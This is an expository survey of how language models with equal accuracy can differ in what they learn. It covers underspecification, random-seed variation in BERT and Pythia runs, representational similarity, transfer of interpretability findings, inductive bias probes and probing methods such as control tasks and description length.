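# Comparing what language models learn beyond their accuracy

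## Why equal accuracy does not mean equal learning

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words before it. Researchers usually compare models by a score, such as how well they predict new text or how many test questions they get right. Other research compares how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, what their internal activity contains, how the loss changes when their weights change slightly, and which procedure they use to get from the input to the answer. Two models with the same score can differ in all of these respects.

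### Scores, runs and representations

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". A good model gives "blue" or "clear" a high probability of coming next and "refrigerator" a very low one.

The loss measures how badly a model's predictions fit a text. For $T$ tokens it is the average of $-\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$, where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $w_{<t}$ is everything before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and its perplexity is 4, the same as for a guess among four equally likely tokens. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of test items on which the model's preferred answer is right. To test grammar, for instance,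 *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) cuts a sentence off before the verb and counts the model as correct if the right verb form scores higher than the wrong one. A model that prefers the right form by 51 to 49 therefore gets the same accuracy as one that prefers it by 99 to 1.

The model is a neural network, a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each lowering the loss on some training text. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Running the same code on the same data with a different seed produces different weights.

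Networks compute in layers, each of which uses the numbers from the previous layer to compute new ones. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network with $L$ layers as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations, and the vector of all these activations is the model's representation of that input at that layer.

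### How three architectures carry information along a sentence

A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state, which it updates after each token. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Smith's lecture *Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes the LSTM's update as a series of steps in which the cell forgets some of the past context, extracts information from the hidden state and the current token, and selects what to add. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the plural "keys" can affect the verb only if a trace of it survives the updates for "to", "the" and "cabinet".

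A Transformer uses attention instead of such a running summary. At each position, it computes how relevant every earlier position is and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their relevance. Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing* that each unit attends to all previous tokens, and that information does not flow from unit to unit as it does in a recurrent network. The position before the verb can therefore draw on "keys" directly, however far back it is. The drawback is that the number of pairs of positions grows with the square of the text's length.

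State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, return to a fixed-size state that is passed from token to token and must hold whatever the model will need later. In simplified form, the update is $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, where $x_t$ is the current input and $h_t$ the state. Because the new state is a linear function of the old one, training is much easier to parallelise than in an LSTM. In Mamba the update depends on the current token, so the network can keep some tokens and let others fade. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, describe these models as an efficient alternative to attention with uneven success at recalling information from the context.

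These designs make some solutions easier to reach than others. None of them settles which solution a training run will find.

### One verb, two rules

Suppose one model has learned that the verb agrees with the subject, and another that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. Both score 100% on "the keys are here" and "the cabinet is here", because the subject is the only noun in each sentence. They differ after "the keys to the cabinet", where the first model predicts "are" and the second predicts "is".

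Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, measured how often rules of this sort give different answers on ordinary text. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off before a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. As a control, they trained networks that received only the nouns, in order. These networks could not reliably find the subject, but they were still right about 95% of the time.

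The full LSTM erred on 0.83% of the sentences and the control with common nouns on 4.2%. The gap is much wider on sentences where the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does from "keys". On these, the LSTM erred in 6.5% of cases with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, while the control erred in 46.4%, close to chance. The pure nearest-noun rule fails on every such sentence by definition. These sentences are so rare that the overall error rates reflect little of this difference.

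The LSTM did not consistently follow the subject rule either. Its error rate rose to 17.6% when four misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb, which fits neither rule. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next word instead of the verb's number, it did worse than chance on the harder cases. So the architecture did not determine the rule, and the training objective mattered a great deal.

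### Underspecification

Machine learning researchers call this situation underspecification, and the standard reference is D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline (a model design, a dataset, a training procedure and a test) is underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good test scores. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, $x + y = 10$ holds for 3 and 7 and also for 5 and 5, and nothing in the equation favours either pair. A training run returns one of the possible models, and which one may depend on the random seed or on a setting that an engineer picked for convenience.

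Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a shortcut that improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so any model that scored as well as possible on that data would use them, and identically trained models should all fail in the same way once the marks are gone. In underspecification, a model with the right rule would have scored just as well, but nothing in the pipeline favored it. The symptom is that identically trained models disagree under new conditions.

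D'Amour and colleagues took five training runs of BERT, a Transformer from 2018, that differed only in their random seeds. They then trained each of the five further, 20 separate times with new seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on tests designed to make superficial cues misleading. The researchers conclude that a result on such a test applies to one trained model, and that claims about an architecture need several seeds. Comparing one Transformer with one LSTM is therefore not enough, since the difference between them might be no larger than the difference between two seeds of the same design.

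### The levels at which models can differ

A model's solution is what it has learned in training, and we can describe it at several levels. The verb example provides a concrete question for each level.

| Level | The question in the verb example | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the model prefer "are" after "the keys to the cabinet"? | The ability to query the model |
| Information in activations | Can a small classifier (a probe) read the subject's number from the activations at "cabinet"? | Activations and labelled sentences |
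| Geometry of activations | Do sentences with plural subjects lie close together in activation space? | Activations for the same sentences in both models |
| Weights and their surroundings | How fast does the loss rise as one moves away from the weights, or from one model's weights towards the other's? | The weights, and data on which to compute the loss |
| Algorithm | If one swaps in the activation for "key", does the verb change to "is"? | The ability to alter activations during a computation |

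Two models with the same architecture and identical weights are the same at every level. Other kinds of equality imply less, and equal accuracy implies almost nothing. It does not even imply equal outputs, because two models that both score 90% may fail on different tenths of the test and so agree on only 80% of the items.

If two models give different outputs, then according to Klabunde and colleagues their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. But models with equal outputs can still have different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show why in *Not all solutions are created equal*, using a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, whose hidden representation is $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden representation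 to $Qh$ but leaves the output the same for every input, because $Q^{-1}$ and $Q$ cancel.

Rescaling a hidden unit can make unrelated inputs look nearly identical without changing the function the network computes. Suppose two inputs have the hidden representations $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the representations become $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, with a cosine similarity of $99/101$, or about 0.98. Reordering the hidden units is the mildest change of this kind. Braun and colleagues give an extreme example, a network that solves its task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items trace the shape of an elephant.

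This freedom has limits. All solutions with the smallest total weights share the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights must also use representations that reflect the task, though tolerating noise in the inputs does not require this. The proofs cover linear networks and the simulations cover nonlinear ones, so how much freedom training leaves a large language model must be tested separately.

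Two language models can give nearly the same probabilities to every token and still have final representations that no linear map connects. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for models, such as GPT-2, whose last step has the form $p(y \mid x) \propto \exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the final representation of the context and $g(y)$ is a vector for the candidate token. If two such models give identical probabilities to every token after every possible context, and their vectors span the whole space, then their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. This guarantee fails if the probabilities are only nearly identical, however close they are. To construct pairs of models that show this, they rearrange the token vectors among themselves and then lengthen them. As the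 vectors grow, both models put almost all their probability on the same top token, so their disagreement about the remaining tokens shrinks toward zero while the final representations stay fixed. Two real models never match exactly, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and it doesn't cover the earlier layers in any case.

Conversely, equal representations do not guarantee equal outputs, because later layers may use the same activations differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict this by claiming that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but the disagreement is mostly about definitions. The paper defines functional similarity by the information about a task that the representations preserve, and representational similarity as the special case in which the task is to reconstruct the input. Two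 models that preserve everything about a sentence therefore also preserve whether its subject is singular or plural, but models can share that one fact and still discard different information about the rest. Neither definition covers how a model then uses the information, so the outputs can still differ.

The algorithm is the hardest level to identify. A complete algorithm determines the outputs, but many algorithms can produce the same outputs, as the two verb rules do on short sentences. Arora and colleagues found different algorithms in architectures with similar accuracy on recall tasks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough that every candidate explanation of their behaviour on simple logical functions could be listed. Several circuits (parts of a network that suffice for a behaviour) reproduced the behaviour, and several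 algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. If one network can have two equally good explanations, finding different explanations in two networks is weak evidence that the networks differ.

### Predicting failures and reusing interpretations

One practical reason to study what a model has learned is to predict its errors. Someone who knows that a model follows the nearest noun can predict which sentences it will get wrong, which is impossible from knowing only that it scored 95%. Even exhaustive tests of the outputs miss some differences between models. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) discusses small networks that draw a picture by computing a colour for each pixel. A network that draws a symmetrical skull may represent the symmetry once and reuse it, but ordinary training usually produces a network with separate, entangled pathways for the two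 halves. Perturbing the weights reveals this. The paper claims that large language models could in principle have the same defect, but whether they do is a conjecture.

The other use is in interpretability, the study of how a network produces its outputs. This work is slow, so it matters whether a finding in one model holds in others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that most of the research has covered only three model families, and treats the transfer of its conclusions as an open question. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, adds that researchers must first specify what is supposed to transfer. He tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in four small Pythia models, each trained with nine random seeds. The heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps in nearly every run, but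 their location in the network varied considerably more. A claim about when these heads form would therefore have transferred much better than a claim about their location.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on 110 pairings of 11 models. They built a probe to distinguish positive from negative film reviews in one model, then applied it to another through a linear map between the two models' activations. The receiving models' own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The transferred probe reached 81.7% when the map was fitted on general questions, 89.6% when some unlabelled reviews were added to the fitting data, and 57.5% when the map was fitted on school mathematics problems alone. The models' activations did correspond, but the map captured this correspondence only when it was fitted on relevant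 inputs.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that findings about reasoning in late layers are unlikely to transfer between models. It reports that models are very similar in the layers before they settle on an answer (0.875 on CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1) and much less similar in the layers after (0.274). The success of probes carried between models is some evidence against this conclusion, since they read activations three quarters of the way up the network. CKA also treats a stretched representation as a different one, whereas a fitted linear map can undo the stretch. Still, a sentiment probe is much simpler than a circuit for reasoning, so its success is little evidence of whether such a circuit would transfer.

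Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An ordinary interface to a closed model returns only text and perhaps some probabilities, so researchers can compare its outputs but not its internals. Comparing training seeds also requires repeated training runs, which are affordable mainly for small models. The largest model Trott used has 410 million parameters. Armstrong and colleagues used models with up to 72 billion, but each is a single trained copy, and the five seeds in that study change only which prompts are drawn.

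## Models that tie on the test and differ outside it

A standard test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains few inputs like "the keys to the cabinet", where two rules give different answers. An out-of-distribution test is a collection of such inputs, built to differ from the training data in a known way.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, used a test of this kind to measure how much the seed matters. They fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on a specific task) 100 times, starting each run from the same published weights. The task was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training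 examples.

On new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 pairs. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. Nothing in these results suggests that the runs had learned different things.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a dataset designed to detect shortcuts that a model could plausibly learn from MNLI. One is the lexical overlap heuristic, which assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that always follows this heuristic correctly labels "The doctor and the lawyer slept" as implying "The doctor slept", but it also labels "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor", which is wrong. It scores 100% on pairs like the first and 0% on pairs like the second.

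On the pairs where word overlap misleads, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across runs, with a mean of 28%. HANS has only two labels, so guessing would score about 50% on either kind of pair. The best run wasn't guessing, even though its 55% is close to chance, because every run scored at least 93% on the overlap pairs where the second sentence does follow. The best runs were therefore sensitive to some difference in sentence structure that had little effect on the worst runs' answers.

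The spread also depends on the construction:

| Premise | Conclusion that does not follow | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
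| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

All 100 runs failed on passives, so something they shared, such as the MNLI data or BERT's original weights, must have led them to the same mistake. On the other four constructions, what the runs shared did not determine the result, so it depended on the random seed. This is underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it.

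McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that fit the training data equally well. Others later tested this idea by examining the loss landscape and layers of the same models. All of McCoy and colleagues' runs shared the same pretraining, the long initial training on general text, and they expected more variation if the pretraining differed too.

### Ten seeds of the same pretraining

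Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained nine new copies of each of five Pythia models, Transformers with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten seeds per size. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the 410-million-parameter runs, whose loss spiked during training and whose accuracy then dropped. The models' individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (a - e)/(1 - e)$, where $a$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $e$ is the share expected by chance. Between seeds, $\kappa$ settled at about 0.5. If both models spread their answers evenly over four options, then $e = 0.25$ and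 $\kappa = 0.5$ means they agree on 62.5% of the questions.

The seeds could have learned the same rules and still differed on the remaining 37.5%, because a model that gives two options almost equal probability can switch between them after a tiny change, and small models have many such near-ties. High agreement can also be misleading. $\kappa$ was highest, at about 0.7, around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had barely started to answer better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were initially choosing the same wrong default answers.

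### How models grow apart while each one improves

Comparing whole probability distributions avoids the problem with near-ties, because a tiny change in the probabilities then counts as tiny. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this for five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and a context $s_{<t}$, it is

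$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid s_{<t}) \log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid s_{<t})}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid s_{<t})},$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $s$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of its expected value over pairs of seeds,

$$\mathrm{conv}(s_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[-\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'})\right],$$

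and average this over contexts, using 4,662 tokens of text held out from training. The highest possible value is therefore 0, and lower values mean that the seeds are further apart.

Convergence went through four phases:

- **Uniform, up to about step 16.** The models give every token roughly the same probability, so the seeds start out fairly similar and hardly change.
- **Sharp convergence, steps 16 to 256.** The models learn how common each token is and predict it at that rate, whatever the context. The seeds become very similar because they are all learning the same table of frequencies.
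- **Sharp divergence, steps 256 to 2,000.** The models start to use the context, and each seed does so in its own way.
- **Slow reconvergence, from step 2,000.** The seeds become more similar again, faster in the larger models. The smallest models finish about as far apart as they began.

The last phase starts as the models get better at using distant context. Researchers associate this ability with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, but the only evidence is this coincidence in timing. They also warn that the early phases overlap with the period when the learning rate is rising, which may explain part of the pattern.

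The loss fell throughout, including the phase in which the seeds' predictions diverged. The loss compares each model with the text, so two models can both improve while their predictions become less alike. Suppose that "She drank a cup of" continues with "tea" 45% of the time, "coffee" 45% and "water" 10%. Early in training, both models give each word a probability of one third. Each has a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and the KL divergence between them is 0. Later, one model gives the three words 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. Both losses have fallen to about 1.00, but the divergence has risen to about 0.21.

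If both models reached the lowest possible loss, each would give 45%, 45% and 10%, and the divergence would be zero again. So models can diverge only while they still have something to learn, which fits Fehlauer and colleagues' results for different kinds of token. The seeds stayed fairly close on frequent tokens after step 256, but on rare tokens they diverged sharply and finished further apart than before training. They also agreed more on function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

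The experiment used ordinary text from the same source as the training data, so models trained with different seeds can differ on familiar inputs too, and average loss doesn't show this. But KL divergence alone doesn't show that the models follow different rules. Two models that have seen a rare word only a few times, in different batches, may just have different estimates of how often it occurs.

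### Seed studies from 2026

Seeds might matter less as models grow, since the larger Pythia models reconverged faster, but results from 2026 do not settle the question. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, which tests whether it helps to train a model on artificial sequences before ordinary text, supports the idea. With three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the measured effect kept its direction and approximate size, except that one seed went the other way on word-for-word recall of text.

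*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the random seed had a large effect on fine-tuning results. Runs with the same data and recipe varied by about twice the ±3.4 percentage points of uncertainty that come from having only 1,000 test questions. The researchers concluded that some differences they had been reporting between recipes were too small to distinguish from this variation.

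These two results may not conflict, since one concerns training from scratch and the other fine-tuning. Both compare average scores rather than accuracy on inputs chosen to separate two rules, so neither directly replicates the BERT experiment. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) comes closer, comparing three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. The median gap between the highest and lowest seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The few phenomena with large gaps tended to be ones the models had learned poorly, which matches the pattern for rare tokens.

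### Testing what a model assumes by adapting it

HANS works because its designers guessed which shortcut to look for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. If a model has learned that its data come from an underlying state, such as the position of pieces on a board, it should use that state when learning something new from very little data.

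Vafa and colleagues' simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The model receives only the moves, which are left, right or stay. From the left end, "right" and "right, left, right" both lead to the second position. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the original model with new labels. A model that relies on the position should give the same prediction for sequences that end in the same place, and often different predictions for sequences that end in different places. The researchers score these two properties separately, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative.

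Every architecture trained on the moves always gave a legal move as its top prediction, but scores on the new test differed widely. The LSTM scored 0.78 for treating the same position alike and 0.92 for telling positions apart, Mamba scored 0.57 and 0.87, and the Transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

Results from the board game Othello suggest that the models track which moves are legal next instead of the state. After training on game records, all the architectures chose legal moves at least 99% of the time. Yet in the adaptation test they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real board. Predicting the next move only requires knowing which moves are legal, so the training did little to make the models track anything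 more.

The best-known result comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's coordinates as tokens. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the predictions explain) above 0.9999. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To find out whether the model used anything like this, they fine-tuned it to predict the force and then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsensical. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions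 and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

They also tried a smaller version of the experiment on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's trajectory with the force at 10 of 450 points and had to predict it at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the result shows only that they failed to recognise where Newton's law applied, not that they didn't know it.

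In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the planetary result reflects how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Dividing each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens hides which tokens stand for neighbouring places, and the model never fully learned this. Without an accurate map, it could not compute distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave a Transformer continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the parameters of the planet's ellipse ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) better than the force (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force better (about 0.999, against 0.9 for the ellipse).

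So the failure is not a fixed limit of Transformers. Still, the reply partly supports the original point, because the model that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately, so selecting models by accuracy would have favoured it. Liu and colleagues also set an easier problem, because the sun always has the same mass in their simulations and the force depends only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. Finding the force in the activations also does not show that the model would use it to learn a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

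### What outputs leave open

If two models reliably give different answers to even one input, they compute different functions. Agreement on a test doesn't prove that they compute the same function, since the next test may separate them, as HANS did for the BERT runs. Behaviour also doesn't show where in the models the difference lies. A BERT run that scores 5% on the misleading pairs would give the same answers whether it failed to represent who visited whom or represented this correctly in its activations but didn't use it to choose a label.

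Fine-tuning changes the model, so a poor result on an adaptation test may come from what the model had already learned or from what fine-tuning did to it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this with 278 small Transformers that differed only in their pretraining seed. The pretraining data contained statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but not their coordinates. The models' final losses were all within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using examples that stayed within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on examples that mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. The models that did worst on these examples tended to be those whose weights had changed most during fine-tuning,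 but most of them had still learned the unmixed task well.

To find the source of the difference, they tried to transfer the skill from a strong model to a weak one in two ways. In one, they trained the weak model to reproduce the strong model's predictions on the original data. This raised the two models' agreement from 81% of tokens to about 83%, but the weak model's accuracy on the mixed examples after fine-tuning stayed at 7%. In the other, they trained the weak model to reproduce the strong model's activations at one layer, and accuracy rose to about 28%. Training a weak model to keep its own original activations had no such effect, so the gain came from the content of the strong model's representation.

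Yang and Park found a similar effect in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, where copying activations from a stronger seed helped a weaker one combine two separately learned facts. The copying helped only in deep layers, and they leave open whether the effect holds for much larger models. They also did not identify what makes a representation good, and simple summaries of its geometry barely correlated with how well a model would adapt.

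## Reading information out of activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a model's representation of it. If a BERT run confuses who visited whom, its outputs alone can't show whether it failed to represent the difference or represented it but didn't use it, so researchers use a probe to look for the difference in the activations.

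### Training a probe

Take the number of the subject in "the keys to the cabinet". The researchers freeze the language model, so that its weights no longer change, and run it on a few thousand sentences whose subjects they have labelled singular or plural. At one layer they save the vector $h$ at a chosen position, here the word "cabinet". On most of the sentences they train a classifier such as

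$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $y$ is the label and only $A$ and $b$ change during training. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They then test the classifier on sentences it has not seen, and repeat the procedure for every layer and every model in the comparison. "Cabinet" is a useful position because the word itself is singular. A probe that answers "plural" there must rely on something the model carried over from "keys".

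A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activations $h$. A multilayer probe puts one or more hidden layers between $h$ and the label, so it can detect properties that no weighted sum reveals.

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, probed Latin words for grammatical attributes such as case and number, and their probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy. Always choosing the most common value of each attribute also gives 65%, so the probe extracted almost no information about these attributes.

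### Control tasks

A probe may beat guessing because of what it learned in its own training. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, "the" is almost always a determiner. If the representation only identifies the word, a probe can still score well by memorising each word's usual tag. Its high accuracy then shows that the model kept the word's identity, which is a much weaker finding than that the model represents grammatical categories.

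Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise a label for each word. They randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "dog", for example, might have tag 17 in every sentence. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

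They applied this to ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018 with two LSTM layers that read each sentence in both directions. For comparison, they ran an LSTM with random weights on ELMo's word vectors.

| Representation | Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
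| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | One hidden layer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Untrained LSTM | One hidden layer | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |

On the model's first layer, the probe's hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy and over 21 points of capacity to memorise. Much of that capacity was unnecessary, since cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to constrain a probe, had no such effect.

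The table also shows that ELMo's second layer is the hardest of the three representations to memorise from. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe on this layer has to use something closer to a grammatical category, while probes on the first layer and on random weights rely on word identity. By accuracy alone, the second layer is slightly worse than the first and barely better than random weights, which would suggest that training taught it almost nothing about parts of speech.

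Selectivity alone is not enough to choose a probe. On the task of predicting which word each word depends on in the sentence's grammar, a simple probe with default settings reached 89.0% accuracy, while one with a hidden layer reached 92.3% but had a selectivity of −0.7. Some of the extra accuracy may reflect structure that the simple probe could not read. The control task also detects only the memorising of single words. A probe might learn to combine several clues that the model never combines, and Hewitt and Liang saw possible signs of this. Their multilayer probe often mislabelled the name "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it combined separate traces of "plural" and "name".

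### Description length

A control task needs a second experiment, and its result is still a difference between two accuracies. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort it takes to reach a good accuracy. They borrow the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that yields the shortest description of it, as Grünwald and Roos (2019) summarise it in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*.

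Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the representations of $n$ words, but only the sender has the labels. The sender wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. An event to which both sides assign probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions make the message short. In the online version of the code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels, since neither side has a trained probe yet. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to predict the next block:

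$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. The receiver can repeat every step, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the probe.

Suppose 1,000 words each have one of two labels, and the blocks end at 100, 300 and 1,000 words. The labels in the first block take 100 bits to encode for any model. The probe on model A gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 words and 0.95 after 300, so the remaining blocks take about 30 and 52 bits. For model B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, and the blocks take about 147 and 225 bits. The totals are 182 bits for A and 473 for B, compared with 1,000 for guessing. The two probes might still reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 words, in which case an ordinary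 probing experiment would show no difference between the models.

The code is therefore short only when a probe can learn the property from the representation with few examples. A probe that memorises the property word by word requires many examples, so its code is long even if it ends up highly accurate. Voita and Titov also found their measure more stable than accuracy. *EigenNoise* (2022) adopts the measure for its stability and because random representations can come close to trained ones on accuracy alone.

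### The objection from information theory

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic problem with asking how much a representation contains. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ a property of it, and $R = f(S)$ the representation that the model computes. The mutual information $I(T;R)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$. The model computes $R$ from $S$ and nothing else, so

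$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

No layer of any model can hold more information about the subject's number than the written sentence does. If no two sentences have exactly the same representation $R$, one could in principle recover the sentence from $R$, so $R$ holds as much information about the number as the sentence does. Different sentences are likely to have different representations even in a network with random weights, so by this measure training would have added no information.

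The objection also undercuts the preference for weak probes. A probe's average loss in bits is at least the uncertainty about $T$ that remains once $R$ is known, so subtracting the loss from the initial uncertainty gives a lower bound on $I(T;R)$. If half the subjects are plural, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.3 bits then gives a lower bound of 0.7 bits, and a multilayer probe with a loss of 0.1 bits gives 0.9. The stronger probe is therefore better for estimating information, because its bound is tighter.

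The inequality is correct, but it only means that the representation can't contain more information than the whole sentence. The vector at a single position can still gain information from layer to layer. At the input, the vector for "cabinet" contains no information about "keys", so attention or a hidden state has to bring that information in. A probe at that position can therefore detect a real increase in information.

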